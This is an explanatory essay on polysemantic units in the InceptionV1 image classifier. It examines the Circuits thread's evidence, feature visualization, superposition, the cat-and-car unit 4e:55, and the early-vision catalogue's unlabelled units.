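# Polysemantic Units in the Catalogues of InceptionV1

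## InceptionV1, its units and how they are given meanings

InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. A team based mostly at Google built it for the 2014 ImageNet challenge, an image-recognition contest with about 1.2 million labelled training images, and won the classification task. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) reports that when the predictions of seven copies of the network were averaged, the top five guesses missed the right class on 6.67 per cent of images. A single copy, given one crop of each image, missed on 10.07 per cent.

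Newer classifiers overtook InceptionV1 long ago, but researchers still study it because of the Circuits thread, a series of short articles that began in the online journal Distill in March 2020. In the series, a group at OpenAI set out to go through the network unit by unit, working out what each one detects and how the units connect. In the opening essay, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote that thousands of hours with individual neurons had led them to think the typical one is understandable. They called their claims speculative and warned that their examples might leave an "overly rosy picture". In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, conference slides from the same year, Olah wrote that the group understood about 3,000 of 10,000 units quite well. He listed among the open questions how widespread units with several unrelated meanings are.

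In April 2020, OpenAI also released Microscope, a public website with pictures for every significant layer and unit of InceptionV1 and several other vision models. Each unit has its own address. OpenAI gave the example of a researcher who claims that one unit detects cars using a wheel detector and a window detector in the previous layer. Anyone can look up all three units on the site. The addresses also make clear which network a claim is about, which matters because five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation.

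### Layers, positions and units

The network passes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels through a stack of layers. Each layer has a grid of positions covering the image and, at every position, one number, called an activation, for each of its units. The sizes below are the ones Szegedy and colleagues published, with layer names from the Circuits articles.

| Layer | Grid of positions | Units |
|---|---|---|
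| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |

After mixed5b, the network averages each unit's activation over the grid, and a final layer turns the averages into scores for the 1,000 classes. The first five layers, which the Circuits papers call early vision, have 1,056 units. All twelve layers together have 5,808, so Olah's round figure of 10,000 presumably includes channels that the table leaves out, such as those inside the branches described below.

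A unit computes a weighted sum and then discards the result if it is negative. For unit *k* at position (*x*, *y*):

activation = ReLU( *b* + Σ *w*(*i*, *j*, *c*) · *a*(*x* + *i*, *y* + *j*, *c*) )

Here *a*(…, *c*) is the activation of unit *c* in the previous layer at a nearby position, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* belong to unit *k* and are learned in training. ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The same weights apply at every position, so one image yields 784 activations for a unit in mixed3b and 196 for a unit in mixed4e. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) notes that units in later layers take in larger patches of the image.

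Each layer from mixed3a on has four parallel branches. One combines units at a single position (a 1×1 convolution), two combine units over neighbourhoods of 3×3 and 5×5 positions, and the fourth takes the largest value in a neighbourhood before a 1×1 convolution. The network then joins their outputs into one list. In mixed3b the branches contribute 128, 192, 96 and 64 units, for a total of 480. The 3×3 and 5×5 branches first use a 1×1 convolution to reduce the number of channels in their input. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, this reduces the 256 units of mixed3a to 32 channels. A ReLU follows this 1×1 convolution, but Olah and colleagues ignore it when they multiply the two sets of weights together to show how one unit feeds another.

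### How a unit gets a label

People give a unit its meaning only after training, by looking at what makes it fire and writing a description. Most of what they look at comes from two tools.

Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a unit. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a Distill article about this same network, describes a procedure that starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation, shifts the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The target can be the activation at one position or over the whole grid. (The article calls the first a neuron and the second a channel, but most of the later literature calls the second a neuron.) Without constraints, the result is high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but doesn't resemble anything in a photograph. Practitioners therefore penalize differences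 between neighbouring pixels, or jitter, rotate and rescale the image before each step so that only patterns robust to these changes survive.

The method is very useful because it separates causes from things that merely accompany them. Apart from what the constraints add, everything in the picture is there because it helped raise the activation. But the picture shows only the extreme of the response, and usually only one version of it. For example, the plain visualization of unit 4a:143 has eyes and downward curves, and a reader would think the unit detects the tops of dog heads. In the article, optimizing several images at once, with a penalty for resembling one another, produced some with no eyes, but the images shared a fur texture. Real photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close to those of dog fur.

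According to the article, the penalty that pushes images to differ can also introduce unrelated things, such as eyes. This makes it harder to count units with mixed meanings, because a spurious second theme looks much like a genuine one.

Dataset examples are the other tool. Researchers run a large set of photographs through the network, record how strongly the unit responds to each, and display the photographs with their scores. These show how the unit responds to the kind of image used in training, and can reveal a second cause of its response that the optimized picture left out. They are less good at showing exactly what the cause is. In his slides, Olah gives the example of 4b:409, whose top photographs are all of dog heads, and asks how anyone could tell from them that the unit doesn't just detect snouts, or some fur that grows only on heads. Feature visualization helped in that case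 because the optimized image combined snout, eyes and fur in the arrangement of a head.

The meaning given to a unit also depends on which photographs one looks at. *Feature Visualization* recommends looking at the whole range of activations, from weak to strong, but most displays show only the top images. Microscope, as InfoQ (2020) reported, showed images that make a unit fire strongly. Over the training set, a unit in mixed4e produces about 235 million activations, one for each position in each image. The top twenty photographs come from the far end of that distribution. Something else that drives the unit to half its maximum may never appear among them, although the next layer still receives those half-strength activations.

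*Feature Visualization* (2017) uses these tools to describe a progression through the network. Google Research's short announcement of the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), summarizes the progression as edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. The article's layer-by-layer appendix reports local textures in mixed3a and mixed3b, and recognizable parts of objects from mixed4a onward. From mixed4d, it also reports units that react to several unrelated concepts.

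### Pure, multifaceted and polysemantic units

*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, ends with a glossary whose terms later work has largely kept. A *feature* is a scalar function of the input, meaning that it assigns one number to an image or a patch of it. Olah and colleagues hold that a network's features correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer. A single unit is the simplest direction, so a feature may coincide with a unit but need not. Most of the disagreement about how clean the units are is about how often features and units coincide.

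A *pure* feature, now more commonly called *monosemantic*, responds to one latent variable, meaning one underlying property of the scene, such as the presence of a car. A *polysemantic* feature responds to several unrelated latent variables. *Multifaceted* is a wider term for any feature that responds to several different cases, including some features that are not polysemantic.

The glossary's example of a unit that responds to different-looking inputs but has a single meaning is one that detects dog heads in any pose. Heads facing left and right have quite different pixels, and over three layers the network detects them separately, in two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other. Later units then respond to either. By contrast, unit 4e:55 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and its visualizations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, which have no common property.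 A polysemantic unit's connections are also hard to interpret. According to the essay, if a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) makes the same distinction, reserving "polysemantic" for responses to unrelated features. Neither source gives a test for "unrelated". The appendix to *Feature Visualization* mentions units in mixed4e that respond to several concepts that still look alike, such as satellite dishes and sombreros. A labeller who names objects would call such a unit polysemantic, while one who names shapes could say it detects only wide, shallow discs. Any count of polysemantic units therefore depends partly on the labeller's vocabulary.

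### Superposition

Olah and colleagues suspected that polysemantic units arise because a layer has more features to store than units to store them in. They called this *superposition*, in which the layer spreads each feature over several units and each unit takes part in several features.

A small invented case shows how it can work. Suppose a layer has two units and must carry three features, each either present or absent at a given position: a dog's snout, a bird's wing and a car's wheel. A snout adds 1 to the first unit, a wing adds 1 to the second, and a wheel adds 1 to both. The next layer recovers the features with three sums, each followed by ReLU:

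- snout = ReLU(first − second)
- wing = ReLU(second − first)
- wheel = ReLU(first + second − 1)

| Present in the image | First unit | Second unit | Snout read | Wing read | Wheel read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snout | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| wing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| snout and wing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| snout and wheel | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each feature can be read out perfectly when it appears alone, even though both units are polysemantic. Errors occur only when features coincide. For example, a snout beside a wing is read as a wheel. If each feature is present at one position in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more coincide at about 3 positions in 10,000, so errors are rare. The readout is wrong at half of all positions if each feature is present half the time.

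*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements. Its network compresses a list of feature strengths *x* into fewer numbers, *h* = *Wx*, and reconstructs the list as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*). For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best layout puts their directions 120 degrees apart. If *b* is zero and each direction has length 1, a lone feature of strength 1 is reconstructed as 1, while the other two come out at −½, which ReLU turns into zero. Two features present together at full strength are reconstructed as ½ each. Unlike the invented scheme, this one also works for a lone feature of any strength, but it needs negative values in *h*, which the units of InceptionV1 cannot take after their ReLU.

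The toy network stored more features when they were rarely active. Given five features of unequal importance that were active most of the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. Given five equally important features, each active 5 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Larger layers can store far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that rare features are the natural candidates for sharing, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. If that carries over to InceptionV1, edges and curves, which appear in nearly every photograph, should be more likely than car fronts to get their own units. Elhage and colleagues were very unsure how much of their toy results would carry over to real networks.

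Superposition implies polysemantic units, since a layer with more features than units must have some unit that responds to more than one feature. But units can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two units and only two features, and that a snout sets the units to (2, 1) and a wing sets them to (1, 2). Both units respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. Yet the next layer can recover each feature exactly, whether the features appear together or apart: the snout is (2 × first − second)/3, and the wing is the same with the units exchanged. The units are polysemantic because the features are not lined up with them, even though there are enough units for both features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) makes this point about language models. Because ReLU acts on each unit separately, features have some tendency to line up with units during training, but Elhage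 and colleagues found that this does not guarantee alignment.

Chance can also make units polysemantic. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights leave some units polysemantic even when there are more units than features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

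A count of polysemantic units therefore does not determine how many features a layer holds. Olah also asks in his slides whether there are "hidden features" that people never notice because each is only ever a small part of many units. A catalogue made one unit at a time would miss them even if every label in it were right. This is one reason researchers later turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a dictionary with more elements than the layer has units.

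## Mixed units that the Circuits authors singled out

The best-known mixed unit in InceptionV1 is 4e:55. *Feature Visualization* presented it in 2017, more than two years before the Circuits essays, as the last of several examples of optimizing multiple images at once. The other units gave fairly coherent sets of images, such as four curvy shapes for 4a:97 and several kinds of ball for 5a:9, but the images for 4e:55 showed cats, foxes and cars. The article describes units like this as "strange mixtures of ideas" and concludes that single units may not be the right pieces to assign meanings to.

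*Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) lists three causes, dropping foxes from the earlier list and adding cat legs. This makes little difference to the main claim, but it suggests that there is no firm count of the unit's meanings. Cat and fox faces are similar enough to pass as one feature, and cat faces and cat legs both belong to cats, so someone strict about the word "unrelated" might count only two meanings, cats and cars.

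### Do cats and cars share something?

Olah and colleagues argue that 4e:55 responds to cats and cars separately rather than to a property they share. Their argument rests on the causal link between an optimized image and the unit's activation. If the unit detected a shared property, the image would need only that property. But the image contains whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which are specific to either cats or cars, so each set of details must activate the unit by itself.

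This is a good argument, but the method behind the 2017 images leaves a gap in it. To keep the images different from one another, *Feature Visualization* computed a table for each image, with one entry for every pair of units *i* and *j* in a layer:

*G*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *a*(*x*, *y*, *i*) · *a*(*x*, *y*, *j*), summed over all positions (*x*, *y*)

An entry in the table is large when two units fire strongly at the same places. Each entry is a sum over all positions, so the table doesn't show where anything was in the image. The optimizer was penalized whenever two images had similar tables. The technique comes from style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, and it mostly measures texture and material. Two images can therefore have very different tables and still share a layout.

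Suppose, for example, that 4e:55 detected two round, bright spots side by side above a horizontal band. A cat's face fits this description, with eyes above a mouth, and so does the front of a car, with headlights above a bumper. Under pressure to vary the texture, the optimizer might render the layout once in fur and once in metal, and the results could look a lot like a cat and a car. The layout is invented, and it stands in for anything that cats and cars might have in common. It does make predictions that differ from those of Olah and colleagues:

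| Test | One shared layout drives the unit | Cats and cars drive it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing of two discs above a bar, without fur or metal | Strong response | Weak response |
| Cat's face with fur and whiskers painted out, eyes and mouth kept | Little change | Large drop |
| Cat's legs alone | No response | Strong response, if legs are one of the causes |
| Weights from mixed4d | Cats and cars act through the same input units | They act largely through different input units |
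| Photographs that excite the unit moderately | Other things with the layout, such as owls or old radios | Mostly poor or partial views of cats and cars |

The unit's response to legs is the best evidence against a common cause. A furry leg has nothing laid out like eyes or headlights, so that layout can't explain all three responses. Any other shared feature would have to appear in a face, a leg and a car's bodywork, which is much harder to imagine than one shared only by faces and the fronts of cars.

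*Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence that a curve detector really detects curves, including synthetic images and a reading of the incoming weights. For 4e:55 it cites feature visualization and refers back to the 2017 article, which also shows dataset examples, but it doesn't report the other tests. In a February 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compared feature visualizations to variable names in a program. He said they are suggestive and carry some causal evidence, but that being confident about a unit requires the sort of detailed investigation his group gave the curve detectors.

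The concepts that share a unit in mixed4e usually look alike, as satellite dishes and sombreros do, which is another reason to be careful about 4e:55. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes another unit that responds to turtle shells and fretted instruments, both of which could be described as a curved body crossed by lines. A shared look is therefore the first thing to rule out for any mixed unit in this layer, and 4e:55 is unusual in having no obvious one. The unit is very likely polysemantic, though the published evidence is thinner than its fame suggests. An introductory article by AISafety.info, *what are polysemantic neurons*, retells the example with the words "as far as anyone can tell", which seems about right.

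### Cars among the dog detectors

Olah and colleagues' other main example concerns a connection between layers. It starts from unit 4c:447, a car detector that appears monosemantic. Its incoming weights combine detectors for parts of a car, including the wheel detector (4b:373) and the window detector (4b:237) from the example in OpenAI's *Microscope* announcement. In an interview printed in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah adds a detector of car bodies, presumably 4b:491, which Olah and colleagues show with the other two.

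The weights from these three units depend on where each part appears. Wheels excite 4c:447 when they are at the bottom of its image patch, and windows when they are at the top. Bodywork excites it anywhere in the patch, but more strongly in the lower part. A bicycle has wheels and a house has windows, but only something like a car has all three parts in the right arrangement.

Olah and colleagues report that the car unit feeds a number of units in the next layer, mixed4d, that seem mainly to detect other things, dogs in particular. Each of these carries a little of the car signal, and mixed4d has no car detector of its own that takes over the signal. The essay's examples are 4d:241, 4d:277 and 4d:417.

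They took the circuit as a sign that polysemantic units are "in some sense, deliberate". Training has no intentions, but if mixed4c already has a unit for cars alone, the network had separated cars from dogs before the weights into the next layer mixed them again. This rules out the explanation that the network never managed to separate the two, perhaps because detecting dogs and detecting cars involve so much of the same processing that any unit for one picks up the other.

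Olah and colleagues attribute the mixing to superposition. The network stores the car signal in units that already detect dogs, which frees a unit for something more important and does no harm as long as dogs and cars don't appear together.

The argument depends on two claims. The first is that 4c:447 is pure, which the essay supports mainly with the recipe in the weights. The second is that none of the 528 units in mixed4d is a clean car detector, which the essay states without describing the search. If both are true, this circuit shows that a clean signal in one layer can become a shared signal in the next, so mixing need not come from a failure to tell things apart.

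It is harder to say whether the mixing is useful to the network. Dogs and cars appear together so rarely that a stray weight from the car unit to a dog detector might do almost no harm, so training would do little to remove it. The mixture would then be a nearly harmless by-product and not a way of saving units. Editing the network could help decide between these explanations. If later layers rely on the car signal in the dog detectors, subtracting it there should make the network worse at recognizing cars. The group was able to make such edits. In his 2020 slides, Olah reports that dropping a unit for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, but *Zoom In* describes no such edit for the car circuit. In the 2023 talk, Olah still called superposition "one hypothesis" for why polysemantic units exist and described the evidence for it in large networks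 as suggestive.

The circuit also matters for labelling, whatever its cause. Unit 4e:55 responds strongly to both cats and cars, so its strongest responses reveal the mixture. The mixture is harder to see in a dog detector with a weak car signal. Suppose such a unit reaches 10 for the right kind of dog and 3 for a car (these numbers are invented, since *Zoom In* gives no sizes). The photographs that activate it most will all show dogs, its optimized image will probably show a dog, and a careful labeller will write "dog". Someone could catalogue all of mixed4d this way and miss the car signal entirely.

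### One weight, 25 connections

Olah and colleagues wanted to read algorithms from the weights, and mixed units caused them the most trouble there. The recipe for 4c:447 makes sense because each connection has one meaning at each end. For example, windows in this position are evidence for a car. Suppose that 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, feeds a later unit that responds to kittens and vans. A positive weight between them might exist because cat faces are evidence for kittens, or because car fronts are evidence for vans. It also makes cat legs count as evidence for vans, which is presumably an accident. With three meanings in one unit and two in the other, a single weight represents six relations. In the essay's example, each unit has five meanings, and nobody can consider the 25 connections individually.

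The difficulty is more than the number of possible readings. Say that feature *i* makes the first unit fire with strength *a*(*i*), that the weight between the units is *w*, and that later layers read feature *j* from the second unit with a coefficient *r*(*j*). If we ignore the ReLU, this connection contributes

*r*(*j*) · *w* · *a*(*i*)

to the effect of feature *i* on feature *j*. With five features at each end, this fills a table of 25 numbers, and the same *w* multiplies all of them. Training cannot strengthen the link from cat faces to kittens through this weight without also strengthening the link from cat legs to vans. A researcher who sets *w* to zero in order to test one of the links removes all 25.

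Other connections have to cancel the unwanted entries. The full effect of one feature on another is therefore a sum over every pair of units that carries them:

effect of *i* on *j* = Σ *r*(*j*, *k*) · *w*(*k*, *l*) · *a*(*l*, *i*), summed over units *l* in the first layer and *k* in the second

When every feature has its own unit, the sum has only one term, and the effect equals the weight, up to scale. If the units are mixed, a single weight gives little information, and computing the sum requires already knowing what the features are and how strongly each unit carries them, which is what the researcher was trying to find out.

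Olah and colleagues thought that one could still describe each thing a mixed unit responds to and reason about its connections to some extent. To solve the problem fully, they hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into a larger one with pure features or to train networks without polysemantic units. Later attempts have mostly resembled unfolding. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) reports that sparse autoencoders can split some polysemantic units in the early layers into cleaner parts.

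### A curve detector that was looking at cups

A unit can also look mixed because the observer has the wrong concept. The Circuits authors concluded that unit 4a:406 is better described as a detector of tilted circles, after photographs suggested that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. It had seemed at first to be a detector of upward-facing curves that also responded, for no clear reason, at two other angles.

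The geometry makes this plausible. A round rim seen from an angle forms an ellipse, with shallow arcs at the front and back and a tight bend at each end. If the unit detects the whole ellipse, then a test with single arcs will get some response whenever the arc matches one part of it, and a plot of response against orientation will show several separate peaks. All of them come from one shape. (Two peaks do not always point to a hidden object: mixed3b has double curve detectors, which respond to curves in two orientations.)

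The Circuits authors used 4a:406 as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. People think of curves and coffee cups as different kinds of thing, and in most of the network they are separate. In mixed4a the network is moving from curves to coffee cups, so whoever labels the unit has to make a judgement.

Olah and colleagues were similarly confused at first by high-low frequency detectors, units in the early layers that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. The detectors now seem to be one of several ways the network detects the edge of an object, especially when the background is out of focus. A labeller who recorded only the objects in the photographs would probably have listed unrelated things.

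The case of 4a:406 may be a slight reason to doubt that 4e:55 is polysemantic. But it is too easy to invent a concept that covers everything a unit has already responded to, and "furry or shiny" would cover both cats and cars. "Tilted circle" is a better concept because it also predicts responses to untested objects. A hoop or a hat brim should excite 4a:406, and a complete ellipse should excite it more than any single arc. Someone who thinks that cats and cars share a hidden property should be able to name that property and a third kind of object that has it.

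### From cases to frequencies

These examples are good evidence that polysemantic units exist in InceptionV1, but they provide almost no information about how common such units are, because the authors chose them to make a point. *Feature Visualization* used 4e:55 as a vivid example of a mixed unit revealed by optimization with diversity, and *Zoom In* and later introductions to the subject used it again. A vivid example would be just as easy to find if one unit in 500 were mixed as if one in three were.

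The Circuits authors describe how common polysemantic units are in words rather than numbers. *Zoom In* says that networks "often" contain them, and in 2023 Olah said that networks are "full of" them. In the podcast interview he said that InceptionV1 has many units without an obvious meaning and also many with very clean ones. According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, the images become harder to interpret in mixed5a, though the concepts behind them are often still quite specific. By mixed5b most of the images are "nonsensical collages", and the units no longer seem to match particularly meaningful ideas. A single figure for the whole network would therefore hide large differences between layers.

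A count made by eye could also be too high or too low. A labeller will record 4a:406 as mixed until someone realises that cups explain its responses, and will record a dog detector with a faint car signal as pure. In his slides, Olah asks whether polysemantic units can be detected without a person inspecting them. That was an open question in 2020, and the closest thing to a systematic survey that the Circuits authors published was a catalogue of the first five layers, which they had labelled by hand.

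## What the early-vision catalogue records and leaves unlabelled

The catalogue covers all 1,056 units in the five layers of early vision and sorts them into families, which are groups of units in one layer that detect variants of the same thing. It was published in 2020 to prepare for closer studies of particular families, not to measure how many units are mixed. But because it includes every unit, whether or not the unit makes a good example, it is better evidence about the typical unit than a famous case like 4e:55.

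### How the authors sorted the units

The catalogue grew out of Olah's project to spend at least a little time thinking about every unit in InceptionV1. He and his colleagues looked at feature visualizations, dataset examples, and a unit's weights, which show how the previous layer builds it and how the next layer uses it. Some units became the subject of whole articles, while many others got "a few minutes of cursory investigation". Readers can therefore learn little from a unit's place in a family about how carefully anyone examined it.

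"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" calls its families ad hoc. It describes some as suspected to be real, and many others as categories of convenience or categories held with low confidence. It compares the work to Mendeleev arranging the elements on cards, sorting them before there was any theory of why the groups exist. Its best argument that some of the families are real is that the same ones appear in other vision models, even beyond the first layer. This is decent evidence, though people who have learned a set of categories on one network may find it easy to see them in the next.

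Families also support the labels of individual units. The catalogue often lists a dozen units in a layer that detect one pattern in different orientations or colours. If a unit looks like a detector of curves facing one way, and the layer has similar units for the other directions, the label is more credible than it would be from the unit's own pictures alone. The curve family is the clearest case, since its members together span all orientations, according to *Curve Detectors*. But a labeller who expects another member of a family may stop looking once a unit resembles one, and miss a weaker response to something else.

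Readers can check some of this by clicking on a unit in the catalogue, which shows the 50 units in the previous layer and the 50 in the next layer with the strongest connections to it. This helps guard against cherry-picked circuits. But a mixed3b unit can take input from 256 units in mixed3a, so the display leaves out about four-fifths of its possible inputs, and readers could miss a weak second meaning spread across many small weights.

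### From edges to heads

What a unit can detect depends partly on how much of the image reaches it. The sizes of the network's filters and pooling steps imply that a unit in conv2d0 receives input from a patch 7 pixels wide, a unit in conv2d2 from a patch 19 pixels wide, and a unit in mixed3b from a patch at most 91 pixels wide. The whole image is 224 pixels wide.

**conv2d0.** *Distill*, an item about the catalogue in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, reports that 85 per cent of the filters in this layer fall into two families. That is about 54 of the 64 units, which leaves about ten. One family is Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to an edge at a particular angle, and the other is colour-contrast detectors. The authors call the filters "messy" compared with those in other models. They suspect that the training signal did not reach the early layers very well, because InceptionV1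 predates techniques that made deep networks easier to train, but they say they have no way of knowing.

A messy filter is not necessarily polysemantic, since an edge detector with some stray colour in its weights still mainly detects edges. But the 85 per cent evidently includes units that only roughly match their family's description, so it does not measure the share of pure units.

**conv2d1.** Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. The next layer uses the pairs to build "complex Gabor" units, which detect an edge regardless of which side is darker. If one filter's weighted sum is *s*, its partner's is −*s*. Leaving out the constants, a unit that adds their outputs with equal weight computes

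ReLU(*s*) + ReLU(−*s*) = |*s*|

The unit responds equally to dark-to-light and light-to-dark edges. It also adds filters that respond at slightly different offsets, which makes it less sensitive to the edge's exact position. Although the two kinds of edge are opposites pixel for pixel, both are edges at the same angle, so the unit is multifaceted but not polysemantic.

Other units in the layer are harder to judge. Some are "Gabor-like" but less selective for a single orientation. Such a unit could be described as a general edge detector or as several edge detectors that happen to share a unit, and the family name fits both descriptions.

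**conv2d2.** About a quarter of the 192 units are line detectors, which prefer one longer line to a short striped pattern. The layer also has detectors for tiny curves, corners and diverging lines, one detector for very small circles, and many units for textures and colours. "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" notes that the shape units fire moderately for incomplete versions of their features. A line detector, for instance, responds somewhat to a small curve that follows part of its line.

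Partial matches affect how one counts mixed units. Suppose a line unit adds up five edge responses along a line, each worth 1, and then subtracts 1 (the numbers are invented). A full line scores 4. A curve that matches the line at three of the five places scores 2, half the maximum, although the unit isn't separately tuned to curves. If every unit that fires for something outside its label counted as polysemantic, most of the shape units in this layer probably would.

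**mixed3a.** This layer has a much wider variety of units than the earlier ones, including curve detectors, small circle and eye detectors, and triangle detectors assembled from lines. It also has black-and-white detectors, which respond to the absence of colour. Almost all of the large weights into such a unit are negative, so any colour suppresses it. Its dataset examples could include greyscale photographs of almost anything, so a labeller who listed the objects in them would find no apparent theme, even though the unit has one simple meaning.

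The name "triangle detector" fairly describes what excites these units most, but it is a poor guide to how the rest of the network uses them. Later units often seem to use them simply as detectors of several edges, or combine them with many other units to find convex boundaries.

mixed3b is the largest of the five layers, with 480 units. Dynamically Typed counts over a dozen families in it, many based on curves, including circles, spirals and S-shapes. Some units detect fur that parts in a particular direction, which is presumably useful because the network must distinguish many dog breeds, and others are crude detectors for very small heads. Some units still respond to quite simple things, such as one colour surrounded by another.

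The boundary detectors in this layer respond to several different-looking things, including a change of colour and a change from fine detail to smoothness, because each is a sign that one object has ended and another begun. For the most part, the direction of the change does not matter. The authors needed the weights to see that the detectors combine these signs, because from visualizations and photographs alone, one might take these units for more edge or curve detectors.

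"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" also describes many mixed3b units that its authors could not categorise. These units have no simple description in terms of edges or textures, yet they aren't specific to any object. Some seem to be developing towards detectors of particular animal body parts but still respond to many other stimuli, which the authors call frustrating.

### Why a unit might have no label

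The authors released the sorting as a data file for each layer, so anyone can count the units left outside the named families. In his 2020 slides, Olah put coverage of early vision at about 80 per cent. If coverage means units that the group understood quite well, that is roughly 845 units, with about 211 remaining. The first layer's ten or so leftovers are a small part of these. Many of the rest are presumably in mixed3b, given its size and the authors' complaints about it. Even if all 211 were there, they would be 44 per cent of the layer.

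A unit in the remaining fifth may detect a single feature that nobody has thought of, or one that would be obvious after a few hours of study. The fifth is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many early units are polysemantic.

The high-low frequency detectors, which puzzled the researchers at first, were once in this position. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports fifteen of them in mixed3a, about 6 per cent of the layer, and the catalogue lists four larger-scale versions in mixed4a. Once the researchers worked out what these units detect, the labellers had a new concept that made sense of the whole family, though the network itself had not changed.

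Further study moves some units from "unlabelled" to "pure" and others from "unlabelled" to "polysemantic". Olah and colleagues report that some units that initially seemed inscrutable came to seem understandable. Olah's slides also show units that were "mysterious at first" and turned out to be meaningful, and others that turned out to respond to surprising mixtures. Olah doesn't give the proportions, so the size of the unlabelled group is a poor guide to how many of its members are mixed.

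The half-formed animal detectors in mixed3b might be true mixtures, in which case they should respond strongly to two or more unrelated stimuli and weakly to anything halfway between them. They might be responding to partial matches, as the line detectors do, in which case the response should rise gradually as a stimulus comes to look more like the body part. Or they might detect a shape that has no everyday name, such as a furry outline that narrows towards one end. An artificial image of that shape, with no animal in it, should then excite the unit strongly. The catalogue reports no tests of this kind for these units, so the question is open for what may be a sizeable part of the layer.

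The labelled units may also be polysemantic, because a family name describes a unit's main response and does not rule out others. There are about four times as many labelled units as remaining ones, so even a low rate of hidden mixing would matter. To use made-up rates, if a third of the 211 remaining units were polysemantic and one in ten of the 845 understood units had a second meaning that the labellers missed, there would be about 70 polysemantic units in the first group and 85 in the second. More than half of the polysemantic units would then be among the labelled ones. Sparse autoencoders are one way to look for such units, and Gorton (2024) later applied them to these same five layers.

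### Whiskers labelled as a cat

The authors compared their sorting with labels from Network Dissection, an automatic method that matches each unit to the concept on a fixed list that best overlaps with its activations. The two often disagree in mixed3b. Many units that look from their dataset examples like detectors of curves, boundaries or eyes were labelled by Network Dissection as weakly correlated with something else, often an object that the authors thought unlikely to be detectable so early in the network.

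The automatic label for unit 3b:372 is "cat", but the unit appears to detect whiskers oriented to the left. Its activity may well correlate with cats, since photographs with prominent whiskers tend to be photographs of cats. But a mixed3b unit receives input from a patch at most 91 pixels wide, which is too small to contain a cat that fills the picture. The unit more plausibly detects a local detail that usually comes with cats than the whole animal.

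The authors' label is also tentative, and they report no experiment on this unit. One could test it by cropping one side of a cat's muzzle and flipping the crop. A detector of left-oriented whiskers should respond very differently to the two versions, whereas a cat detector's response should hardly change. (Flipping a whole face would be a poor test, because most cats have whiskers on both sides.) Testing the unit on the whiskers of a seal or a rat would help show whether its response depends on cats at all.

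Correlation can be similarly misleading for other things that appear together. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, which follows units of other networks through training, describes one that detected roads before it detected cars. The unit may really have changed this way, but roads and cars appear together in so many photographs that a change in the best-matching label is weak evidence of a change in what activates the unit.

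A fixed list of concepts can make a count of mixed units too high or too low. If "left-oriented whiskers" isn't on the list, a unit that detects only those whiskers gets a weak match to "cat" and looks like an impure cat detector. A unit that responds to one listed concept and one unlisted concept may get a single label that hides the mixture. Human labellers also have a limited vocabulary, but they can add to it as they go, as the catalogue's labellers did with high-low frequency detectors. Their judgements are subjective and slow, though, which is partly why the catalogue covers only five layers.

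### The units after mixed3b

The catalogue covers 1,056 of the 5,808 units in the twelve layers up to mixed5b, or 18 per cent. The other 4,752 could be much less or much more polysemantic than these without contradicting the catalogue.

The 18 per cent is a large sample but not a random one, because the authors chose these layers partly for being particularly easy to study. The layers are close to the input, their circuits are only a few layers deep, and they have fairly few units. Their features also differ in kind from those in later layers. Unit 4e:55 can mix cats with cars because earlier layers have already assembled the parts of both. It is five layers beyond mixed3b, and the patch that can influence it is large enough to cover the whole image. A conv2d0 unit, whose patch is only 7 pixels across, can mix an edge with a colour but not a cat with a car.

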